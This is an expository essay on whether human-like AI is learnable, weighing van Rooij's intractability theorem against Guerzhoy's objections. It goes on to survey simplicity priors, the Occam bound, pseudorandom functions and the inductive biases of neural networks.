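One reply is that the theorem doesn't concern arbitrary distributions, since samplability is already a restriction. According to Guerzhoy, both the original paper and van Rooij suggest that this restriction is significant. It does answer the complaint that the theorem merely repeats the no-free-lunch results. A typical rule that assigns a random answer to every string of a thousand bits would need a table of 2^1000 entries, and no efficient program could produce examples of it. The theorem shows that learning remains hard even after we exclude such rules.

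But the restriction excludes very little that matters for human behaviour. A program that types random letters is efficient, so its output is samplable, although people seldom write strings that break every rule of grammar. The class also includes telling bright pictures from dark ones and Hirahara's encrypted shares. Premise 1 places D in this class but doesn't establish whether D is one of its easier or harder members. Guerzhoy says that a proof that D is "almost" arbitrary would be highly interesting, but the paper doesn't contain one.

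Another reply is that human thought is open-ended, but the number of situations a rule covers tells us little about how hard the rule is to find. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can bring any belief to bear on any new problem and can in principle produce infinitely many different thoughts and sentences. They regard this *domain generality* as the reason cognition is so hard to model. Yet addition applies to infinitely many pairs of numbers, and a child's textbook contains a rule that covers them all. Predicting one bit of a cipher's output is very hard to learn, even though the task is very narrow.

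A stronger version of the reply is that people can act on any rule that somebody explains to them. If a teacher told a patient pupil the keys of one of Hirahara's sources and then showed her some encrypted shares, she could work out the hidden bit. Human behaviour would then seem to include even the hardest sources. But Hirahara's construction works only because x doesn't reveal the keys, and here they are part of the situation, because the teacher has stated them. Instead of discovering the keys from examples, the learner has to learn to follow instructions, and this single skill would work for all possible keys.

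### Three people with pen and paper

The open-endedness reply has a more technical form. People with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, a property called *Turing-completeness*, which van Rooij and colleagues mention as a standard assumption about cognition. One might argue that records of human behaviour must then contain examples of every efficient algorithm, including the ones that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this argument repairs the proof. People have limited working memory, and it is far from obvious that they can execute an arbitrary algorithm in their heads. When they use paper, the data may include their written steps, which may make learning easier. D also contains only what people actually do, which may not include everything they could do in principle.

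Three cases, all of which Guerzhoy mentions in some form, help to show what the reply would need.

A spy can encrypt a message with a one-time pad, a secret list of random bits that is as long as the message and used only once. She compares the message with the pad bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the message is 1011 and the pad is 0110, she writes 1101. An observer who sees the message but not the pad can't predict what she will write, even with unlimited data and computing power, because all sixteen possible results are equally likely.

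The spy's behaviour is unpredictable because the observer lacks information, whereas the theorem is about cases in which a good program exists but is hard to find. Guerzhoy considers the problem unnatural, because anyone who may choose what to leave out of the data can make learning impossible. If the data included the pad, the rule would be easy to learn, since each bit she writes depends on just two others. Even without the pad, it is easy to be human-like here, because a program that writes four random bits produces exactly the results that the spy might have produced.

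A person could compute a published cryptographic hash function by hand. Such a function turns a text of any length into a short string of bits. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to find a text that produces a given string. Guerzhoy gives hash functions as an example of a mechanism that could make behaviour unlearnable, and notes that no one has shown such behaviour to arise naturally among people.

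If somebody computed a hash function by hand, a learner that saw only the texts and the results would have little hope of working out the procedure. But designers publish their hash functions and programmers write code for them, so a learner that has all human data also has the code. Guerzhoy argues that if the data contained Python code for every algorithm people execute, the learning problem would very likely be tractable. He thinks such code probably exists for the known cases in which people carry out algorithms of this complexity. He acknowledges that nobody has code that generates human-like behaviour in general, or has shown that anyone could write it.

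Another reason a published hash function doesn't help the theorem is that a function can be hard to reverse without being hard to learn. The hash function is one fixed function, so a learner can have its program built in. This is fair here because anyone can look the program up.

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game, out of 4,032 ways to pick a square and a different square to move to. A program that has learned only the rules therefore makes legal moves about 200 times as often as one that picks squares at random. It can then learn which openings people like and which threats they tend to overlook. It may never predict every move, because a player's choice can depend on her mood or on what she read the night before. But to be human-like, it only has to choose moves that a person might choose, even if they aren't the best ones.

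Chess is much closer to ordinary life than the other two cases. The player's behaviour follows public rules and widespread habits, and we have no reason to think its regularities are encrypted.

The reply would be stronger if it used the example of a person who memorises a short secret key and uses it for years with a good cipher (in cryptography, a *pseudorandom function*). Such behaviour is hard to learn if good ciphers exist. But it is very rare, and success in AI-by-Learning is an average over all situations. If one situation in a million is of this kind, a program that fails in all of them loses one millionth of its score. Other people can't predict the output either, so failing to predict it hardly makes a program less human-like. Guerzhoy therefore asks anyone who repairs the proof in this way to argue also that the unlearnable part of the data is interesting in itself.

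To reach van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion from such cases, one would have to show that much of ordinary behaviour depends on the brain as an encrypted message depends on its key. If it did, the examples would contain enough information to determine how people respond, but no feasible computation could extract it. The proof gives no evidence that brains are like this, though Guerzhoy's objection doesn't rule it out.

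### How van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem

Van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short review in which they warn psychologists against replacing human participants with AI systems. They write that training AI systems to scale up to human-level cognition is intractable, and that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. In a Radboud University news item, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition and that companies "won't even be able to get close".

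These statements go beyond the theorem even if we accept premise 4. The theorem concerns only how computing time grows with n, so it doesn't give a running time that could be compared with the lifetime of the sun.

A footnote in the review limits the impossibility claim to predicting human performance "in a domain-general sense" and allows that AI systems may predict or mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks. This concession is sensible, given what such systems can do, but the proof doesn't support it. Perfect-vs-Chance has only two possible behaviours and is about as circumscribed as a task can be. If hardness carried over from arbitrary sources to human behaviour in general, it would also carry over to behaviour on narrow tasks. If we exempt narrow tasks because they have helpful structure, we have to ask whether broad tasks have it too.

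The review doesn't cite Guerzhoy, and van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to him.

### An older way of dealing with intractability

In 2008, van Rooij proposed that the problems human minds solve must be tractable (the *tractable cognition thesis*). When a theory violates this thesis, she and her colleagues recommend the smallest revision that makes the theory tractable while preserving the idea behind it.

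One such revision, familiar from van Rooij's earlier work, is to restrict the inputs. Suppose a theory holds that people adopt the most coherent combination of beliefs. Someone who can accept or reject each of 100 beliefs has 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations to consider. If people only ever have about ten beliefs in doubt at once, the number falls to 1,024. Finding the most coherent combination would then still be intractable in general, but easy on the inputs people actually face.

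We could treat AI-by-Learning in the same way. Since it is intractable for arbitrary distributions, we would look for restrictions that make it tractable and then check whether human behaviour satisfies them. The two cases differ because psychologists know that people form beliefs, so a theory that makes this infeasible must be wrong. Engineers have no such guarantee that they will succeed in building a human-like AI, and there may be no helpful restriction that applies.

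Guerzhoy argues in his survey that the existence of humans comes close to guaranteeing that producing organisms that use language is tractable, because the Earth is a physical system that produced them. If the problem were intractable, he argues, then either P = NP or humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. He would sooner doubt the widespread belief that P and NP differ than accept such an accident. The argument gives some reason to think that a feasible process can lead to minds. But evolution never had to reproduce a given distribution of behaviour from samples, and anything it produced would have counted as a success. The Earth's history therefore doesn't show that anyone can learn D from records of what people do.

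### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy believes that attempting a reduction from a known hard problem to learning genuine human behaviour is conceptually possible, though he doesn't claim it would succeed. The reduction would first need a precise definition of "human-like", because without one the distribution D isn't a mathematical object and nobody can prove a theorem about it. The definition also has to exclude trivial successes, such as the program that always looks on in silence. Guerzhoy mentions an extended Turing test as one possible standard for language, in which people, including experts, can't distinguish the system's output from a person's in any context. This standard is stricter, but it depends on the judgements of human experts, which are no easier to define mathematically than human behaviour itself.

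A repaired proof would also need a family of tasks that grows with n and includes many possible targets at each n. If human behaviour stayed fixed while only the situations got longer, a learner with the right program built in could succeed at every length. The targets might be, for instance, all the ways of life that human societies could have developed. Whoever repairs the proof would then have to specify which ways of life are humanly possible and how their number grows with n.

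The remaining task is to prove that this family is hard to learn, which would usually be done by a reduction. The present proof has a reduction, but it works only because every samplable distribution counts as a possible form of human behaviour. In a repaired proof, every distribution that the reduction produces would have to be a plausible form of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy adds that a proof would have to deal with inductive biases, because a learner may have preferences that happen to suit human behaviour even if a blind search would take for ever. This isn't a separate requirement, since a proof that no efficient learner succeeds on the whole family would cover learners with every kind of bias. But it does explain why the family must be no broader than human behaviour. If it is broader, a learner may fail on the family as a whole and still have the bias it needs to learn how people behave.

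Guerzhoy says he hasn't shown that D is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable, and he accepts that we may never find a good inductive bias for training it. In his view, the extent to which learning from experience works is a contingent fact about our universe, and anyone who claims that it must fail in a particular case needs evidence about the universe.

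## What a short description gives a learner, and what it does not

Guerzhoy's objection is compatible with an inductive bias that suits human behaviour, but it doesn't identify one. The oldest general candidate is a preference for functions with short descriptions. This preference would explain why most people who see a function map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11 expect it to map 0 to 0. "Return the input" is a much shorter rule than the cubic formula that fits the same three examples but maps 0 to 9. If human behaviour also has a fairly short description, perhaps a learner that prefers short descriptions could find it.

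Such a learner would need surprisingly few examples, but, as with the cipher, it might still need an impossible amount of computing time.

### The length of the shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so they can print fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^n strings of length n.

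We can also treat a function with yes/no inputs as a string by listing its answers in a fixed order. The clinic's rule about fever, age and smoking becomes a string of 2^30 answers, which a very short program can print. But a typical function of thirty inputs has no description much shorter than the full list of its answers.

The length also depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using an interpreter, which is a program of fixed length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that a string's complexities in two languages therefore differ by at most a constant, which depends on the languages but not on the string. Theorists can usually ignore this constant because they let the strings grow while it stays the same.

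For a single target, the constant can matter a great deal. Someone could design a language in which a one-bit command runs a complete program for human behaviour. Human behaviour would then have a complexity of about one bit, but only because the designer put the program into the language, just as one could build the answer into a learner. Calling a function simple is therefore informative only if we chose the language without that function in mind.

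No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, because some short programs run for ever and no general method can identify them. Anyone can prove that a string is simple by giving a short program for it, but proving that a string is complex is much harder. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit L, and the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. On typical machines, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So even if a record of human behaviour has no description as short as ten thousand bits, we probably couldn't prove it.

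### Letting shorter programs count for more

A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions before any data arrive. In the best-known version, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, a program of L bits has weight 2^(−L), so ten extra bits divide a program's weight by 1,024. No program may be the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. To make a prediction, the learner discards every program that doesn't fit the data so far and combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

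Suppose the true rule gives yes/no answers and has a program of 1,000 bits. This program starts with weight 2^(−1000), and the learner never discards it. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belonged to programs that gave the wrong answer, and the learner discards that weight. Since the total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−1000), the vote is wrong at most 1,000 times, regardless of the number or order of cases.

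Describing the rule in a different language changes this guarantee by at most the length of an interpreter. If the interpreter is 100,000 bits long, the learner may make up to 101,000 mistakes instead of 1,000. It will still learn the rule eventually, but the guarantee is useless to someone with only 50,000 cases, so the choice of language is itself an inductive bias.

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because the learner would have to consider infinitely many programs and know which of them never halt. A practical learner has to settle for one short program that fits the data.

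### Seventy thousand examples and 2^1000 programs

In 1987, Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved that finding one short program is enough. Their theorem is often called the *Occam bound*, after the medieval philosopher associated with the advice to prefer simple explanations. It follows from the bound for finite classes. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so at most that many programs, and a learner that finds one that fits needs only

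m = (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For a program of 1,000 bits, an error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, this is (693.1 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 70,000.

Blumer and colleagues showed that a learner doesn't have to find the shortest program, as long as the length of the program it finds grows more slowly than the number of examples. Suppose a learner produces programs of up to 100 × √m bits from m examples. Under the formula, it needs about 48 million examples, and its program is up to about 693,000 bits long, far shorter than the list of answers it has to reproduce. A learner that simply stores the examples gets no such guarantee, because its table grows as fast as the data.

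Goldblum and colleagues use a version of the bound that still works when no short program fits the data perfectly, and that covers programs of all lengths at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a program on new cases exceeds its error on n examples by at most

√((L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Reducing this margin to one percentage point for the 1,000-bit program takes about 3.5 million examples, which is fifty times as many as before but still feasible.

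None of these results gives a way to find the program. There are 2^1000 candidates, a number with 302 digits. A computer testing a billion billion programs a second since the Big Bang would have finished only those up to about 117 bits long.

A search that tests programs one after another also gets stuck on the first one that runs forever. *Levin search*, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, avoids this by running all programs side by side and giving each program of L bits a share of about 2^(−L) of the computing time. Whenever a program finishes, the search checks whether its output solves the problem. If an L-bit program would solve the problem in t seconds by itself, including the check, the search needs about 2^L × t seconds to reach that solution.

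If t is a thousandth of a second, a program of 20 bits takes about 17 minutes to find, and a program of 40 bits takes 35 years. Each additional bit doubles the search time but, by the Occam bound, adds only 69 to the number of examples needed for an error of 1%.

Levin search can do better than this if it runs learning methods instead of individual rules. Each program then receives the examples and prints a rule, and the search checks whether the rule fits them. In the factor 2^L, L is now the length of the learning method, which may be much shorter than the rule. For example, a short program can cross off the conditions that referred patients fail to meet, and its length barely changes if the clinic asks a million questions instead of thirty. Levin search therefore learns conjunctions in polynomial time without being given this method, although the constant factor is far too large for practical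 use.

If a class of short rules has no fast learning method, however, Levin search won't be fast on it either.

### Functions that are short and fast but can't be learned

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1984 how to construct such a class, which consists of *pseudorandom functions*. Their construction starts from a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random to every efficient observer. In the precise definition, which Finzi and colleagues reproduce, an efficient test can do better than guessing at telling the output from coin tosses, but only by an amount that becomes negligible, in the same sense as in AI-by-Learning, as seeds get longer. Such generators exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions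 exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

Suppose a generator turns 128 bits into 256, and we want a function of 128 yes/no answers. We pick a random 128-bit string as the key and feed it to the generator. We keep the left half of the output if the first answer is no and the right half if it is yes. We feed that half to the generator again and use the second answer to choose between the new halves. After 128 steps, the first bit of the remaining string is the value of the function. The program is the generator, a loop and a 128-bit key, and it runs in a tiny fraction of a second.

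To anyone without the key, the function looks like a table of coin tosses. All possible paths form a tree with 128 levels, and we can replace the strings on it with truly random ones, one level at a time, until every value is a coin toss. If an efficient observer could tell the original function from this final one, the replacement at some level would have to make a noticeable difference. But each replacement only exchanges outputs of the generator for random strings, so the observer could also tell these apart. The size of the tree doesn't help the observer, who has time to look at only a small part of it.

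Suppose an efficient learner could predict the function correctly on 51% of new inputs. We could then train it on some values and test it on others to tell the function from a table of coin tosses. On coin tosses it would average 50%, so a reliable 51% would show that there is a key. No efficient observer can tell the two apart, so no such learner exists, even if it may choose which inputs to train on.

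Here any efficient learner fails on almost all keys. This is stronger than a worst-case result, which would show only that some keys are hard. But as with the cipher, a few thousand examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited time.

Programmers use functions of this kind every day. Finzi and colleagues describe how JAX, a software library for machine learning, produces random numbers. It encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a cipher, using a seed as the key. The rule that turns each position in the sequence into a random number is short and fast to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to learn it without the seed.

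Making functions simpler still does not generally make them learnable, as Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989. One of their arguments uses the RSA cipher, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret number can decrypt it. In a toy version, we encrypt a number by taking its third power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31. To decrypt 31, we take its seventh power and again keep the remainder. The seventh power is the product of 31, its square and its fourth power, which leave remainders of 31, 4 and 16. The product of these remainders is 1,984, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. The secret number here is 7, which is easy to find for 33, but nobody knows a feasible way to find the secret for numbers with many hundreds of digits without knowing their factors.

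Kearns and Valiant turn this into a learning problem. The input contains the encrypted message, its square, its fourth power and so on, and the output is the last bit of the original message. In the toy version, the input (31, 4, 16) has output 0 because the original message, 4, is even. Anyone can produce such examples by encrypting their own messages, so the examples give an attacker no new information. A learner that predicted the last bit noticeably better than chance would therefore break RSA.

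Because the powers are already in the input, the only computation left is to multiply certain numbers and take a remainder. A Boolean formula of moderate size, built from "and", "or" and "not", can do this. So no efficient learner can handle all Boolean formulas of moderate size unless RSA or a related problem is easy. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for simple neural networks with a small fixed number of layers and for *finite automata*, machines that read their input once from left to right and remember only which of a limited number of states they are in.

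Even a function that is simple and quick to compute may be impossible to learn efficiently. If the size of the human genome, for example, showed that the mind has a short description, we could put an upper limit on the number of examples needed to learn human behaviour, but we would not know whether any feasible search could find that description.

### Evidence that neural networks prefer simple functions

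Engineers mostly train neural networks instead of searching through lists of programs. These networks are simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually means *stochastic gradient descent*, in which a computer repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, and they could fit the examples with a huge number of functions that fail on everything else. Yet they often do well on new cases, so they must have a useful inductive bias.

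In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed that networks are biased towards simple functions before training. They studied a small network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. There are 2^128 such functions, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

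Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion trials. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The frequencies closely followed a formula in which the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, the second most common half of that, the third a third, and so on. If the formula holds for all functions, the most and least likely differ by a factor of about 10^39, though ten billion trials can confirm only a small part of this range. All the common functions were simple, according to a measure based on how well their tables compress. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on complex functions, it did badly on new inputs.

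Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same bias in language models. They gave GPT-3 number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which produces 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of the model.

GPT-3's training text, which is full of regular patterns, may not be the only source of this preference. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-2 models with random weights, which had never seen any text, also produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones. They also trained image-recognition networks on tables of data, such as airline delays, by turning each table entry into a pixel. The networks predicted well even though the resulting images had no spatial structure, and a bound based on simplicity accounted for most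 of their performance.

These experiments don't prove that networks work because of simplicity bias, since some other property of the same networks might be responsible. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) therefore varied the bias itself. It used networks whose units apply a function called tanh. These networks strongly prefer simple functions if their initial weights are small, and have a weaker preference if the weights are large.

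Researchers trained two kinds of network, one strongly biased toward simple functions and one weakly biased, on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. For simple targets, the strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes than the weakly biased one. For very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit was no better than chance on any target.

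According to Mingard and colleagues, even the weakly biased network produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as an average function. This bias was still too weak to offset the number of functions with complexity K, which grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 are together about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 50, and the network will probably fit the data with a function that is too complex.

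The same pattern appeared in experiments with small sets of images, including 1,000 handwritten digits, where networks with larger initial weights made more errors. This is good evidence that simplicity bias helps networks generalise on simple tasks, but it is less clear how much the bias explains about large language models. Mingard and colleagues say they want only to explain why networks generalise at all, and they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that arise during training.

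### Doubts about the simplicity bias

If networks favour simple functions before training, the cause must be their design. Others attribute the bias to the training procedure, since networks tend to learn simple functions first and more complex ones later. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites a test in which Chiang and colleagues replaced gradient descent with other methods, including one that set the weights at random until the network fitted the training data. The resulting networks still did well on new cases, so gradient descent can't be the only source of the bias. In the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, too, gradient descent found roughly the functions one would expect from random sampling.

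But not every network design favors simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions that many kinds of networks compute when their weights are random. Networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, nearly always computed simple functions. In networks with sine or tanh units, larger weights or more layers sharply increased complexity. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any level of complexity. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new cases. The researchers suggest that ReLUs and similar components became popular because they suit real-world data, which would mean that engineers found a good bias by trial and error.

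*Neural Redshift* also shows that what is simple for a network can differ from what is simple for a programmer. In one task, the network receives several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and must classify whether their sum leaves a small or a large remainder after division by M. A program for M = 4 is as short as one for M = 10. Yet a ReLU network learned the rule only for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. When M is small, the answer changes more often as the sum increases, and ReLU networks are biased towards functions that change slowly. They also struggle to learn parity, which is whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd. So evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions doesn't mean that they can find every short program.

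A preference for simplicity can also be too strong. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, had a computer design new units for over 20 data sets, choosing whatever made the trained network most accurate on cases it hadn't seen. For image classification, the new units were hardly better than the standard ones, and some looked almost the same. On 16 tables of data, where standard networks usually do worse than a simpler method called decision trees, the new units closed the gap by helping the networks learn more complex functions. In a table, a small change such as a different day of the week can change the answer completely, which seldom happens with images. These results are compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' result on tables, since a bias can be much better than none without being the best available.

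Another problem arises when a simple rule and a complex one both fit the training data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues trained networks on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the digit was simpler. They report that scrambling the digits reduced the networks to chance, while scrambling the vehicles made no difference, so the networks had ignored the vehicles completely. This doesn't contradict the Occam bound, which guarantees only that a short rule works on new cases from the same source. On those cases the digits predict the label as well as the vehicles do, but a rule based on digits fails once digits and labels no longer go together.

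Such *shortcuts* would be a serious problem for a learner of human behaviour, which might find a simple rule that holds in most recorded situations but fails in unusual ones. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues for distrusting very simple solutions to problems that took nature millions of years to solve and have puzzled engineers for decades. One of its proposals is to detect shortcuts with a deliberately limited network, on the theory that anything it can learn is probably too simple to be the intended rule. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that even without an obvious shortcut, a network may do worse on one group of cases than on another merely because that group is more complex for the network to learn.

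### Measuring what a learner with limited time can use

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it classes the output of a pseudorandom generator as simple. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the learner's limits into account. Given a source of data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that runs within the limit and assigns probabilities to possible data. They choose the one that minimises

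length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X)).

The second term is the number of bits that someone who already has P needs to record the actual data. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the source, which is meant to measure structure. They call the second term the source's *time-bounded entropy*, which is meant to measure whatever looks random to an observer with limited time.

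Suppose a source prints a million bits, of which a random 11% are ones. A short program that knows this percentage can compress the record to about 500,000 bits, and nothing can compress it much further. The epiplexity is therefore tiny, and the time-bounded entropy is about 500,000 bits. A long article or a collection of animal photographs should have a much higher epiplexity, because a longer program can use grammar, facts or the shapes of animals.

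Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom generator's output has almost no epiplexity. Suppose a generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time needs only 128 bits to specify the result. For an efficient observer, the result has a time-bounded entropy close to a million bits and practically no structure to learn. Strictly speaking, the theorem is about what happens as seeds get longer, like other results in cryptography.

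In the opposite case, a process with simple rules produces a lot of useful structure. AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, without using any human games, so its network has a short description: the rules and the training method. A player without time to repeat the training can't do much with that description, but the trained network contains a lot of knowledge that can be used immediately. Similarly, an observer of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, can save time by learning how the moving shapes on the grid behave. Human behaviour might also have such regularities, which a learner could use without knowing the shortest description of the brain.

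Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a network and plotting its prediction error over the course of training. The area between this curve and the final level of error indicates how much the network has absorbed. They use these estimates to help explain why training on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than training on images. They stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, which may not be useful for a particular task.

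The formal definition also limits only how long P may run, not how long it takes to find P. Suppose a data set consists of a million inputs and outputs of one pseudorandom function whose key never changes. The best program then contains the key and predicts every output, so the key counts as structure, even though no efficient learner could discover it. The theorem about generators avoids this problem because the seed is random, so no program can have it built in. The estimates from training avoid it too, because a network that can't find the key makes no progress in predicting the outputs. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could restrict P to programs that a given training procedure can reach, but the amount of structure in the data would then depend on the procedure.

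## Kinds of structure that make learning feasible

Some functions with short descriptions, such as pseudorandom functions, can't feasibly be learned. *Favourable structure* is a regularity in a target or its data that lets some feasible learner succeed, even though no feasible learner could succeed on the whole broad class. Some of the candidates researchers have studied only reduce the number of possible targets, and with it the number of examples a learner needs, while others also shorten the search for the right target.

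### Locality and symmetry

A function is *local* if we can compute it from pieces that each depend on a small neighbourhood of the input, such as a patch of a photograph. It has a *symmetry* if some change to the input, such as shifting the photograph sideways, leaves the output the same or changes it in a predictable way. Convolutional networks are designed for functions with both properties. Each unit in a layer receives only a small patch, and all units apply the same weights to their patches.

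These assumptions greatly reduce the number of weights. A layer with one unit for each pixel of a 32-by-32 black-and-white picture has 1,024 units. If every unit receives every pixel, the layer has 1,048,576 weights. If every unit receives only the three-by-three patch around its own pixel, the layer has about 9,200, and if the units also share their weights, it has nine. Fewer weights mean a shorter description, so by the Occam bound the learner needs fewer examples. Goyal and Bengio call such assumptions "training data in disguise" in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020).

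Symmetry without locality would help much less. Suppose any labelling of the 2^1024 possible pictures could be correct, as long as shifting a picture never changes its label. If pixels shifted off one edge reappear on the opposite edge, a picture has at most 1,024 shifted versions. A learner that has seen the label of one version can label all of them, but it still has to learn a separate label for each of at least 2^1014 groups of pictures, a number with 306 digits.

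An experiment in *Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) also suggests that locality matters more than symmetry. It compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Two were convolutional: a standard one, and one with separate weights at every location, which removes the built-in symmetry but keeps the locality. Both did significantly better than networks in which each unit received input from the whole previous layer. The networks were small by today's standards, so the experiment shows only that locality can account for most of the advantage.

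Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way destroys locality. Related pixels no longer lie side by side, so a convolutional network loses its advantage. A fully connected network with random initial weights learns as well as before, because it never used the arrangement. Some questions about ordinary pictures aren't local either. For example, you can't tell from any small patch whether a tangled string forms one loop or two. Building in a wrong symmetry can also do harm. A digit classifier designed to give the same answer when a digit is turned upside down will confuse 6 with 9. Goyal and Bengio note that the flaws of an imperfect assumption show most on large data sets, where a model could have learned the right regularity from the examples.

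### Few interactions among many variables

A target function has *sparse interactions* if it is a sum of terms that each involve only a few inputs. For example, a clinic might compute a risk score by adding points for fever, points for smoking, and extra points if a patient has both. Roberts (2021) argues in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* that people can learn the laws of physics because these laws have this form.

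Roberts counts how many numbers a physicist would have to measure under increasingly strong assumptions. Suppose a system has 100 variables. If any group of them can interact, and each group has its own strength, the physicist has to measure 2^100 numbers, or about 10^30. If at most three variables can interact at once, there are 166,751, including the constant and the terms with one variable. If the variables form a line and each interacts only with its neighbours, there are 99. If the strength is also the same everywhere, there is only one. Roberts's example of the last case is the theory of light and electrons, in which the electric charge sets the strength of every interaction. A physicist who has measured the charge can predict the result of almost any experiment on light and matter in which the electron's small mass can be ignored.

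The search is also feasible for a target with at most three inputs per term. Each example gives one linear equation in the 166,751 unknown strengths, and standard methods solve such systems in polynomial time. A learner needs fewer examples if most of the strengths are zero. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025), a paper about the theory of deep learning, cites a method by Negahban and Shah that needs on the order of s²n examples for a function of n yes/no inputs with s terms. For ten terms and 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 examples.

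The number of inputs per term has to be small. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten inputs out of 100, so a linear system with one unknown for each choice would be far too large to solve. A target may also have sparse interactions only when expressed in the right variables. A cat is easy to describe in terms of whiskers and pointy ears, but a learner that receives pixels has to find the ears first, and each ear depends on many pixels.

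### Functions made of smaller functions

A function that recognizes ears in an image can work in stages, combining pixels into edges, edges into shapes, and shapes into ears. Such a function is a *hierarchy* of smaller functions, each taking only a few inputs from the level below.

Suppose a function takes 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and is smooth in the sense that changing its inputs by at most 0.1 changes its value by at most 0.1. We could store it in a table by dividing each input's range into ten intervals and recording one value per cell, but the table would have 10^1000 cells. Theorists call this exponential growth with the number of inputs the *curse of dimensionality*.

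Now suppose the function is a binary tree. It combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. With 1,000 inputs, the tree has 999 two-input functions, because each one replaces two numbers with one. If each function is smooth in the same sense, a table of 10 × 10 cells is enough for it, for a total of 99,900 cells. Errors can add up over the ten levels of the tree to about ten times the error of a single table. Making each table ten times as fine in each direction compensates for this and takes about ten million cells, few enough to store on a phone.

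Poggio and colleagues proved the corresponding result for neural networks. For an accuracy of ε, the number of units in a network with a single hidden layer grows as (1/ε)^n for n inputs, and no slower growth is possible if we know only that the target is smooth. For a deep network whose connections follow the tree, the number grows only as (n − 1)/ε². This bound still holds if the deep network has extra connections.

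This theorem shows that a good network of moderate size exists, but not that anyone can find its weights from examples. This limitation matters because hierarchies are so common. Danhofer and colleagues call a function *compositionally sparse* if we can build it from a polynomial number of functions that each take at most a small, fixed number of inputs. They prove that every efficiently computable function has this property. At each step, a computer changes a few bits in a way that depends on a few other bits, so writing out all the steps of a program gives a circuit of tiny functions. If the program is efficient, the circuit has polynomial size.

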